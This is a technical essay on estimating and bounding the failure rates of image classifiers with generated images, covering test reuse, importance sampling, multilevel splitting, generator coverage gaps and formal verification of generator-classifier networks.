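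The correction is unnecessary if the tester reports only the largest of the ten ordinary limits. The limit for the digit with the highest true error rate is too low at most 5% of the time, and the largest limit is at least as high as that one. So 100,000 passes, 10,000 for each digit, support δ-correctness for δ = 0.0003 at 95% confidence. The stricter figure matters when the tester makes a separate claim about each of the ten digits.

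### Repairing a classifier and testing it again

After fixing a classifier, a developer may want to rerun the same images to check the fix. Suppose a classifier fails on 30 of 10,000 draws, and the developer retrains it with those 30 images added to the training data. It then passes all 10,000. The limit of 0.0003 doesn't apply, because (1 − p)^n is the chance that a classifier passes n images drawn independently of it, and this one was trained on 30 of the images. In the extreme case, it has only memorised those 30, and its failure probability is still about 0.003, ten times the limit. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) states the general principle that statistical validity belongs to an experiment, not to the number it produced.

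Reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy even when nobody trains on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated data with random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes. They kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the reused test set was over 63%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 1.4 percentage points for a test set of that size, but the result was 13 points too high.

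Fresh draws solve the problem, and here a generator has a real advantage over a collection of photographs. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the cost for T successive versions:

T · ln(2T/α) / (2t²).

Testing 20 versions with an estimation error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence for all of them together takes about 33,400 new images per version, or 668,000 in total. Labelling that many photographs by hand would be expensive. A small generator can produce that many images easily, but any human audit would have to start again for each version.

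A tester can also keep a sample secret. Suppose the developer finds and repairs errors using other images, and learns only whether each version passed all 10,000 secret ones. If testing stops at the first pass, the developer knows only that every earlier version failed, so the secret images can't influence the next version in any other way. Testing 20 versions on the same sample gives 20 chances of a lucky pass, which raises the limit only from 0.0003 to ln(20/0.05)/10,000, or 0.0006.

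Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply this kind of counting to a harder case, where the search continues after each success. For 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and the same 2,000 test examples were used to decide which changes to keep. Keeping whichever change scored best led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, nearly a fifth of all changes kept. Their method returns only the decision about which change, if any, to keep, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision histories grows. It kept no false improvements and reached about the same final accuracy.

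In those runs, keeping the best-scoring change inflated the final improvement by only 0.43 percentage points with 2,000 test examples and 0.15 with 10,000. Sun and colleagues also note that reused benchmarks often mislead less than the worst-case theory allows. A reused sample may be good enough for comparing ordinary accuracies, but an error of 0.15 points would be five times as large as a claimed failure probability of 0.03%.

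### Importance sampling

Plain sampling needs many draws when failures are rare. The standard error divided by p is √((1 − p)/(np)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p draws. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in powers of ten, with a probability of 10^−r requiring 10^(r+2) draws. If the toy classifier errs only when z is above 4.5, which has a probability of 3.4 in a million, plain sampling needs about 29 million draws.

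Importance sampling draws from another distribution, q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change:

1. Choose q, for example a Gaussian with mean 4.5 and variance 1.
2. Draw n latent vectors from q, and generate and classify their images.
3. Give each failure the weight φ(z)/q(z), where φ is the density of the generator's own noise. Give each pass the value zero.
4. Average the n values.

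A failure that q produces 1,000 times too often thus counts for a thousandth. The average is correct in expectation as long as q can produce every failure, because the weight φ/q cancels the effect of drawing from q instead of φ. In the toy case, about half of the draws fail, each with a weight of at most 0.00004, and about 500 draws give a 10% error. This weighting can't be applied to the guided searches described earlier, because they have no known q to divide by.

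The method depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the classifier also errs when z is below −4.5. The true failure probability doubles, but a Gaussian centred on 4.5 produces such a z with probability of only about 10^−19. The tester would report half the true value with a small standard error and have no sign that anything was wrong.

A poor choice of q also does more harm as the latent vector gets longer. Suppose a tester widens the noise in each entry from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5. The weights vary little if the vector has one entry, but with 64 entries they vary so much that, by the usual rule for weighted samples, a million draws give about as much information as seven unweighted ones.

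It can still work well in many dimensions if something else reveals the right direction. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) estimates how often a soil slope collapses when 200 Gaussian numbers describe the ground. It used a fast approximate analysis to choose the centre of q, and 300 runs of the slow model then gave a probability of 0.00091, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. Plain sampling would need about 46,000 runs for similar precision. The paper also fits a lognormal curve to an ordinary random sample and reads the rare-event probability off its tail. That estimate was 2.7 times too high, which shows the risk of extrapolating from common outcomes to rare ones.

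When no such guide exists, adaptive methods learn q in stages. The cross-entropy method starts with an easier event, such as a low margin, fits q to the draws where that event occurs, then repeats with a stricter event. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that the estimates become less stable when failures occupy several separate regions. Newer methods, including the one in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026), use a mixture of learned distributions instead of one. A mixture makes it easier to cover several regions, but the method still has to find them first.

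### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting also works in stages, but it needs no formula for q. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They applied it to random changes in a network's inputs, such as the pixels of one image. The same steps work on latent vectors, using the score s(z) = −m(z), which is zero or more when the classifier fails:

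1. Draw N latent vectors from the Gaussian and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach, or set it to zero if that level would be above zero.
3. Record the share of vectors at or above the level.
4. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N vectors again.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps. Reject any step that takes the score below the level, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the Gaussian distribution.
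6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Suppose the toy classifier's score for "3" rises steadily with z and overtakes its score for "8" at z = 4.5. The levels then fall at about z = 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26. A tenth of the vectors that pass one level also pass the next, starting with a tenth of all vectors at the first, and 34% of those that pass the last level are failures. The estimated failure probability is 0.1^5 × 0.34, or 3.4 in a million.

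Step 5 takes most of the computation. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 vectors and 1,000 moves for each, or ten million runs of the network per level. The toy case therefore takes 50 million runs, roughly what plain sampling needs for similar precision. For a probability of 10^−10, the method takes about 90 million runs, compared with a trillion for plain sampling.

The main test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, with 500 properties that formal verification had already settled. At least one input violated each of 172 properties, and the other 328 held for every input. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the others. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed eight of the 172. For those eight, finding no violation put the violation probability below about 3 × 10^−10 with 95% confidence, but the properties were still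 false. Splitting typically took three seconds, while plain sampling took three minutes.

On larger image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the estimates matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for a comparison. The estimates for rarer failures could not be checked this way. Webb and colleagues stop a run and report zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e^−250 in one experiment. A reported zero therefore doesn't show that there are no failures, and no plain sample could check a probability that small.

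The estimate is unbiased if step 5 produces perfect samples at every level and the scores vary continuously. With a finite number of moves, neither the copies nor the levels are fully independent. Webb and colleagues found that colour images, with about four times as many pixel values as MNIST digits, needed more moves for the same accuracy. Splitting also relies on a more basic assumption, that rising scores lead towards the failures. The spike in C′ violates this assumption because the score stays at a safe value until z is almost at z*. At an early level, splitting discards the vectors near the spike and follows rising scores elsewhere.

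Zhao lists 15 papers that estimate probabilities of this kind, and several use splitting. Ten of the 15 measure failures around one chosen input, and three cover the whole input distribution, as δ-correctness does. Most of the evidence that splitting works on classifiers therefore comes from tests around single inputs. A tester can also use splitting across a generator's whole latent space, because the generator's noise is Gaussian, but the scores may be less helpful there than around one image.

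Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, try to improve the score itself. They train a network to separate known failures from normal inputs, then measure how close each new input comes to the failures. On 100 MNIST images with random changes to the pixels, a million plain draws per image gave an average failure probability of 0.0040. The learned scores gave almost the same value, while an older version of splitting gave 0.0096, which is 2.4 times as high. This is good evidence that the choice of score matters, but weaker evidence about rare events, since plain sampling needs only about 25,000 draws to estimate a probability of 0.004 with a 10% error. The method also can't help a tester who hasn't found any failures yet, because it needs labelled failures for training.

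Wang and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This holds even if the tester stops early, provided the estimated share at each level is not too high on average. A tester who wants to show that failures are rare needs protection against an estimate that is too low, but this guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability. The 3/n limit from a plain random sample provides that protection without any assumption about where the failures are.

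## Whether results on generated images hold for real images

The 3/n limit and any formal proof about a generator's latent space apply to images from that one generator, but in use a classifier receives photographs or scanned digits. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) reports that, for three classes, a standard photo classifier failed between 17 and 145 times as often on real photographs as on generated ones. But some of the specific errors found on generated images recurred on real photographs.

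### What generators leave out

A mode is a cluster of similar images in the data, such as 8s with an open top loop. A generator drops a mode if it draws images from that cluster far too rarely or never. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) distinguishes precision, the ability to produce plausible images, from recall, the ability to reproduce the full diversity of the data. A generator that draws only one neat style of 8 has perfect precision and very poor recall. Poor precision causes false alarms, which a human audit can remove. Poor recall causes the search to miss errors, and an audit of the generated images can't find them because the relevant images are missing.

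An early measurement of a generator's diversity used the birthday paradox. If a generator draws N different images equally often, the chance that s draws include a duplicate is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N), which reaches 50% when s is about 1.2√N. Arora and Zhang (*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, 2017) generated batches of faces, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. For a common type of GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the GAN could produce about 115,000 distinct faces (they round up to 160,000), fewer than the 200,000 photographs in its training set. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the GAN had not simply memorised its data.

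On CIFAR-10 cars, a different GAN produced duplicates in batches of only 50, which suggests about 1,800 distinct cars. A tester who drew 10,000 images would then see each car five or six times on average. The 3/n limit still holds for that generator, but it covers very few distinct cars. Arora and Zhang point out that the test can underestimate diversity, because a single image with a 10% probability would cause duplicates in small batches even if the generator could produce millions of others.

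The birthday test doesn't identify what is missing. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared the objects in 10,000 generated scenes with those in 10,000 real ones, using a segmentation network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. A GAN trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. They then took real photographs containing these objects and searched for the closest image that the later layers of the GAN could produce. The reconstructions usually omitted the people and fences rather than distorting them. The resulting pictures look realistic, so a person inspecting them has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Newer GANs did better, but even the best of three bedroom generators produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

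Researchers now usually measure recall with a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of features. In feature space, they draw a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 0.06 for BigGAN, 0.18 for the later StyleGAN-XL and 0.35 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists 0.28, 0.53 and 0.57 for the same three families. Both papers rank the families in the same order, but the values depend on how recall is measured.

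A recall of 0.35 therefore doesn't mean 65% of real images are missing. When Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet photographs against other real ones, recall was only about 0.5. For another model, raising k from 1 to 3 raised recall from 0.44 to 0.70. The measure can also move in the wrong direction. In *M3-Score* (2026), an evaluation of generated radiology images, recall rose as the experimenters removed modes, because the size of each ball depends on the images that remain. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a test in which 0s gradually replaced the other generated digits. Recall did not change until all nine other digits had disappeared.

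Vashist and colleagues prefer the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Diffusion models cover real photographs better than the older GANs by this measure too. But a tester would need to know the share of real images that a generator omits, and a distance in feature space doesn't give that.

### Newer text-to-image models

Better-looking images do not guarantee better coverage. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) generated training sets for 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts contained only class names, accuracy tended to fall with newer models. The decline was larger in object detection, where average precision was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 with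 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 with images from Qwen-Image (2025).

Conversely, classifiers trained on real photographs were increasingly accurate on images from newer generative models. A tester who upgrades the generator could therefore see the failure rate fall even though the classifier has not changed. Prompts based on detailed captions of real photographs improved coverage considerably, but they require a collection of such photographs.

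Other measurements show the same narrowing. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often 32,000 visual concepts appear in real images and in images from four generators. All four generators had a longer tail of under-represented concepts than of over-represented ones. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) matches 1,712 real photographs with generated versions of the same content and finds that the generated ones have cleaner framing and less of a documentary look. A classifier that often misclassifies badly framed snapshots would probably make fewer errors on the generated versions.

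Generators can also produce rare things too often. Wiles and colleagues found blue crayfish in 9% of 100 generated crayfish images, while only about one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue. If a classifier failed on half of all blue crayfish and on no others, its failure rate would be 4.5% on the generated images and 0.005% on real crayfish. A tester who knows the real frequency can correct for this by estimating the failure rates for blue and other crayfish separately and weighting each by how common that group is in reality. This correction doesn't work for kinds of image that the generator never produces or that the tester hasn't thought of.

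### A bound on the real failure probability

Let P be the distribution of real images of class c, Q the distribution of images from G_c, and B the set of images to which the classifier gives any class other than c. The real failure probability is P(B) and the generated one is Q(B). The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(P, Q) = the largest value, over all sets A of images, of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

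Since B is one of these sets, P(B) − Q(B) can't exceed the distance, and so

P(B) ≤ Q(B) + TV(P, Q).

Suppose the classifier passes on 10,000 generated images, which puts its failure probability on generated images below 0.0003. If the distance between the generated and real distributions is 0.05, its failure probability on real images is below 0.0503. The distance accounts for 0.05 of that limit, so testing a million more generated images would hardly lower it.

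We can't tighten this bound without knowing more about the classifier. If 5% of real 8s have an open top loop and G_8 never generates one, a classifier could classify every generated image correctly and still misclassify all of those 8s. Its failure probability on real 8s would be 5%, exactly the amount that the missing mode contributes to the distance.

Nobody can compute the distance directly, but a detector of generated images gives a lower limit. If it flags 90% of generated images and 10% of real ones, the distance is at least 0.8, because the flagged images are one possible set A. The detector in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) missed at most 4% of the images from GPT Image 2, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and wrongly flagged 33 of 4,412 real images. If the same detector setting produced both figures, the distance between those collections is at least about 0.95, so the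 bound allows a failure probability of 95% or more on real images.

*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A classifier trained to tell which of four models made an image was right 100% of the time, even when the images were heavily blurred. The distance between any two of those models must therefore be close to 1. By the triangle inequality, at most one of the four can be much closer than 0.5 to real photographs.

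### Why the bound can be empty

For many generators, a short geometric argument puts the distance at exactly 1. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear: it divides the latent space into a finite number of regions and computes

G(z) = Wz + b

on each, with a different matrix W and vector b for each region. If z has p entries and the image has d pixels, each region produces a flat piece of at most p dimensions inside a d-dimensional space. When p is smaller than d, that piece has zero volume, just as an ideal flat sheet takes up no volume in a room. Finitely many such pieces also have zero volume together.

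Let A be the set of all images that G can produce, so Q(A) is 1 by definition. If the real distribution has a density, it gives probability zero to any set of zero volume, so P(A) is 0 and the distance is 1. The bound on the real failure probability is then at least 1, which tells us nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Smooth generators have the same problem. One of the MNIST generators described below turns 64 numbers into 784 pixels, and its counterpart for faces turns 511 numbers into 49,152 colour values.

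The conclusion depends on treating brightness as continuous. Stored images have a finite number of brightness levels, so their distribution strictly has no density. After rounding, the distance can fall below 1, but it isn't guaranteed to become small. The zero-volume argument also doesn't apply to a diffusion model that starts from as many random numbers as the image has pixel values, but the distance between its images and real photographs could still be large.

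Total variation is a strict measure because it includes differences that may not affect the classifier, such as a faint texture left by the generator. Comparing only the classifier's outputs on real and generated images would avoid this, but it requires running the classifier on real images of known class, which would directly give the failure rate on real images.

Another option is to allow small differences between images. Suppose we could pair random real images with random generated ones so that all but a share η of the pairs are within ε of each other. A real image in a close pair can be misclassified only if its generated partner has an error within ε, so

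P(B) ≤ η + the chance that a random generated image has an error within ε.

The last term requires a local robustness proof around each sampled image. η is the bigger difficulty, because a digit shifted by two pixels is already far from the original under the infinity norm. For the small ε that local proofs can usually handle, most real digits may have no generated partner within ε.

### Two GANs trained on separate halves of the data

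Fijalkow and Gupta tested how much their measure, global correctness, depends on the generator. MNIST has only 6,000 training images per digit, so they used EMNIST, a larger collection of handwriting with about 34,000 per digit. They split it into two halves, trained a GAN on each with the same procedure, and tested several classifiers on both GANs. The results were much the same, and they conclude that global correctness does not depend dramatically on the generator if it is good and well trained.

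The experiment shows that the estimate is stable when the training sample changes. It is much weaker evidence that either GAN covers real handwriting. If both omit open-topped 8s, their estimates will agree for every classifier, and both searches will miss the same errors. GANs of the same design do seem to share some omissions. Bau and colleagues studied one GAN design trained separately on churches and bedrooms, and both versions generated too few people. Arora and Zhang found that the diversity of a GAN's images grew with the size of its discriminator, and the two EMNIST GANs presumably had discriminators of the same size.

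A larger change to the GAN's training data did change the results. The small classifier's error rate was more than six times as high on images from the augmented GAN as on images from the simple one, although the two GANs had the same architecture. Comparing a GAN with an autoencoder and a diffusion model would be a more demanding test than comparing two GANs, but all three could still fail to generate the kinds of images missing from their shared training data.

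### Latent robustness and accuracy on real images

A comparison with real images is more informative than agreement between generators. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) trained five classifiers on each of three tasks: MNIST digits, the sex of people in celebrity photographs, and bedrooms versus churches. They trained a separate generator for each class. To measure latent robustness, they encoded a real image as a latent vector and used gradients to find the smallest change to the vector that made the classifier wrong. They measured pixel robustness the same way, except that they changed the pixels directly. The table gives the results for the celebrity photographs; the two kinds of distance are on different scales.

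| Training | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, generated | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass only | 95.0% | 95.9% | 0.0037 | 0.080 |
| Standard | 97.5% | 98.2% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| Augmented images | 96.5% | 97.5% | 0.0033 | 0.091 |
| Noisy images | 96.8% | 97.1% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| Augmented and noisy | 94.7% | 94.9% | 0.0135 | 0.083 |

A classifier trained on noisy images was about 3.5 times as robust to pixel changes as one trained the standard way, but its latent robustness was almost the same. Across the celebrity and scene classifiers, latent robustness increased with accuracy on real images and had no positive association with pixel robustness. On MNIST, however, pixel and latent robustness were correlated. For photographs, a classifier that resists small pixel changes may therefore be no better at handling the broader changes a generator makes.

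These results support using a generator to rank classifiers, with some caution. Each task has only five classifiers, and the gradient search may miss the smallest move. At the setting shown in the table, roughly half of the smallest changes to faces contained visual artefacts, so some of the distances may reflect weaknesses of the generator.

Accuracy on generated images was within one percentage point of accuracy on real images for all five face classifiers. The match was less reliable for scenes, where the classifier trained on noisy images had an error rate of 6.5% on real photographs and 2.5% on generated ones. The generated images were easier for all ten photo classifiers and harder for all five digit classifiers, so a tester can't apply the same correction to every task. In each task, the real test images came from the same collection as the generator's training images, and photographs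 from another source could give a larger gap.

### Do the same errors occur on real photographs?

Wiles and colleagues tested this. They generated images of a class with the text-to-image model Imagen and collected those that a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet got wrong. They then used a captioning model to describe these images and used the descriptions as new prompts. If a description raised the failure rate, what it described was a possible cause of the error. The classifier called a generated fly a bee 0.0014% of the time, but 0.72% of the time when the prompt included "it is on a flower". It called a generated crayfish a chain-link fence 0.00047% of the time, but 1.73% of the time when the crayfish was in a net.

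They then collected 30 real photographs for each of four web searches. The number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two with flowers, and the number of crayfish classified as fences rose from zero to four with nets. These samples are too small to settle whether the flowers and nets made a difference. If they made none, both fly errors would fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time, and all four crayfish errors would fall in the net group about 6% of the time.

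A larger test covered 36 other errors, with up to 100 web images per search and five ResNet-50 networks. Six of the errors recurred on real images, and the table compares four of those six. The rates for generated images come from one network, while those for real images are averages over five.

| Error | Added description | Generated, before and after | Real, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
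| Robin as hummingbird | flying | 0.0032%, 7.35% | 1.10%, 10.31% |
| Chameleon as agama | orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15%, 1.01% | 1.70%, 4.35% |
| Lighthouse as submarine | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041%, 12.5% | 0.38%, 2.68% |
| Lighter as candle | with a flame | 5.37%, 41.67% | 0.65%, 2.63% |

In all four cases, the added description also raised the error rate on real images, so the generator helped find real weaknesses. The size of the increase carries over much less well. Adding "flying" multiplied the robin error rate by about 2,300 on generated images and by about nine on real ones.

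The other 30 errors did not occur on any of the real images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few images to reveal them, which is plausible for errors with a rate of 1% or less but doesn't explain all 30. For six of them, the rate on generated images with the added description was at least 12.5%. If the rate on real images were that high, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 images would be less than two in a million. For example, the classifier labelled white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs in 42% of generated images and in none of the real ones. Either the searches returned photographs that didn't match the descriptions, or these errors depend on how the generator draws the object.

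### Generated images are often easier

Overall failure rates differed even more than the rates of specific errors. With simple prompts, the classifier failed on 0.11% of generated Persian cats, 0.48% of flies and 0.93% of crayfish. On real ImageNet test photographs of the same classes, it failed on 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the generator produces more typical images. Wrong labels in ImageNet may also account for part of the difference. If the rates for real photographs come from ImageNet's usual 50 test images per class, they are imprecise, but the 95% interval for flies still starts at 2.2%, more than four times the generated rate.

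*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap even with deliberately unusual images. Its images, generated with Stable Diffusion, combine 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials. One example is a backpack in a wheat field. The vision model CLIP classified these images more accurately than real photographs. It scored between 94% and 96% on the generated images, compared with 75% on ImageNet and 67% on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show household objects against varied backgrounds.

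To build a harder test set, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that four models all got wrong, then had people check them. The 4,835 remaining images also misled models not used in the selection. One of these models, a version of CLIP, scored 22% on them, compared with 11% on real ImageNet photographs selected in the same way. This shows that the errors are common to many models, but showing that the same combinations of object and background cause errors in real photographs would require photographing those combinations.

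### Retraining on generated images

If generated images expose real weaknesses, training on them should improve accuracy on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared a small classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet alone with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet plus either more ImageNet photographs or generated images.

| Additional images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
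| None | 55.7% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Generated images | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

On ObjectNet, the generated images helped slightly more than additional real photographs did, by 1.3 percentage points. This is the most encouraging result for retraining, because the ObjectNet test images are real. On ImageNet, however, the additional real photographs helped much more. The experiment also used only generated images that the selecting models had classified correctly, so it does not test whether training on a classifier's errors corrects them.

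The gain on the generated test set was more than four times the gain on ObjectNet. Some of the larger gain probably comes from the classifier learning the style of Stable Diffusion, which made both the training images and the test images. A developer who retrains a classifier and tests it on fresh images from the same generator could therefore greatly overestimate the improvement on real photographs, even though the classifier can't pass by memorising particular images.

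A classifier trained on generated images can also learn less about fine detail. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real training photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without generating new images. Training on the results lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 73.0% to 70.5%, and from 51.6% to 37.6% when the classifier could use only fine detail. Detailed captions did little to improve texture in generated images. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) addresses a different problem, class names with more than one meaning, by giving the generator a real training photograph along with the name. This reduces the number of images that show the wrong kind of object, but it also makes the new images depend on photographs the developer already has.

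## Formal proofs about every image a generator can produce

Sampling tests only the latent vectors that are drawn, while a formal proof covers every vector in a stated region of latent space. Neither covers real images that the generator never makes. In 2020, Serrano and colleagues proved a small vision network accurate on just over half of a two-dimensional region, after 208 hours of computing. Later methods need only seconds per proof, mostly because each proof covers a line or a very small box instead of a whole region.

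### Passing bounds through the network

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. The generator and the classifier are both stacks of layers, so a verifier can treat their composition C(G_c(z)) as one network. The condition here is that the margin m(z), the score of the intended class minus the highest other score, is positive throughout the region R.

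The simplest method passes intervals forward. It starts with the range of each latent entry, computes a range for every unit in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute the next layer's, and continues until it has a range for the margin. Suppose z is a single number between −1 and 1, the generator makes an image of two pixels,

x₁ = max(0, z) and x₂ = max(0, −z),

and the margin is m = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂. Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that m lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The lower limit is negative, so there is no proof, even though the classifier is right everywhere. (The true margin is 1.5 − |z|, which never falls below 0.5.) The method fails because it allows both pixels to be 1 at once, and the generator can't make that image.

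Splitting the region solves the problem here. When z is between 0 and 1, x₂ is always 0, so m is at least 0.5. The other half works the same way, and the two halves together cover R. A branch-and-bound verifier discards the pieces it has settled and keeps splitting the rest.

Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. The verifier can bound each pixel above and below by straight lines in z, instead of by a fixed range. For z between −1 and 1, x₁ is at most (1 + z)/2 and x₂ is at most (1 − z)/2. The z terms cancel in the sum, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and m is at least 0.5. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines such linear bounds with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won the field's annual competition in 2026. It had also won in 2025.

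A verifier gives one of three answers. It returns "proved" when the lower bound on the margin is positive on every piece of R. It returns "counterexample" when it finds a latent vector with a negative margin, and it reports that vector. If the 1.5 in the example were 0.9, z = 1 would be such a vector, with a margin of −0.1. It returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or memory, or the pieces reach a minimum size, before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

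Serrano and colleagues point out that verifiers work better with a few latent numbers than with hundreds of pixels, so a generator can make proofs easier. But it also adds layers, and loose bounds usually get looser with each one. Halving the range of every latent entry gives four pieces for a two-number vector but about 1.8 × 10^19 for a 64-number one, the same growth that rules out a grid of test points. Verifiers can instead split on ReLU units, treating the active and inactive cases of a unit separately, but k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases.

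### Soundness

A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. The interval method without splitting is sound but incomplete, because its range contains every margin the network can produce and some that it can't. PyRAT is a verifier described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Its developers call it complete for ReLU networks because it will always reach a true or false result "given enough time", though a large network could take too long to verify in practice.

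A search errs in the opposite direction. It can underestimate the range of outputs because it tests only some of the inputs. SobolBox, a 2026 entry that came twelfth of 13, runs the network on evenly spread inputs and uses optimisation to push the outputs towards their extremes. If the resulting range excludes a violation, it reports the property as proved. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox would report a false proof for a classifier with one steep spike between the tested inputs, like C′ in the earlier argument about finite samples.

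A method that is sound in theory can still give a wrong answer when run on a computer. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but networks run in floating point, so a margin very close to zero can change sign depending on the order of the additions. The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

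Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. But when tools give different answers, the organisers accept "proved" unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. The designers of one image benchmark kept some cases with known adversarial examples to catch such mistakes. Another entrant, ACT, checks whether outputs from sampled runs of the network fall within the bounds it computed, because a single output outside them reveals a bug.

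### A map of proofs for a distance estimator

Serrano and colleagues objected to random search because its sample is finite and because its latent vectors are meaningless noise. A developer can't learn anything from the 64 random numbers behind a failure without looking at the image. The researchers replaced the noise with two coordinates that describe the scene: the car's distance d from a lane marker and its yaw angle θ, the direction it faces relative to the marker. They trained a decoder on 10,000 labelled images from a driving simulator to draw a 16 × 16 pixel view for any pair (d, θ). The right answer for each view is then the d given to the decoder.

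Both networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units in the decoder and one in the distance estimator. The verifier, dReal, can handle curved functions such as the estimator's tanh, and it splits boxes until they reach a fixed precision. The region ran from 0.37 to 3 metres left of the line and from −0.03 to 0.17 radians of yaw. Serrano and colleagues divided it into 400 cells, each covering about 13 centimetres and 0.6 degrees, and used dReal to try to prove for each cell that the estimate was always within 25 centimetres of d.

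In a second experiment, they trained on images in which half of the lines had a break of varying width. The decoder captured the break in a latent variable z. They allowed an error of 50 centimetres and used 242 cells.

| Result | Two coordinates | Two coordinates and z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved | 218 (54.5%) | 89 (37%) |
| Counterexample | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Unknown | 126 (31.5%) | 65 (27%) |

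The first map took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. Finding counterexamples took less time than finding proofs. The counterexamples were concentrated near the line at negative yaw and about three metres away at positive yaw. A developer can use this pattern to decide where to collect more training images.

The map also gives an upper limit on the failure probability. If every state in the region is equally likely, the estimator fails on at most 45.5% of them, the share of cells without a proof. That limit is certain, but the true figure could be far lower, because one bad point is enough to mark a cell as a failure and an unknown cell may contain no errors. Random draws of d and θ would give a much narrower range within seconds, at 95% confidence. Random draws would also keep the meaningful coordinates, so that part of the objection supports a better generator, not specifically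 proof.

The second experiment covered a narrow range of inputs despite its many cells. It varied z only from −0.1 to 0.1, an interval containing about 8% of the probability of a standard Gaussian, and d over only 25 centimetres. An estimator that always gave the middle of that 25-centimetre range would have been within 13 centimetres everywhere and passed easily. More than a third of the cells still had counterexamples, so the result is much stronger evidence of the estimator's weakness than of how much the proofs can cover.

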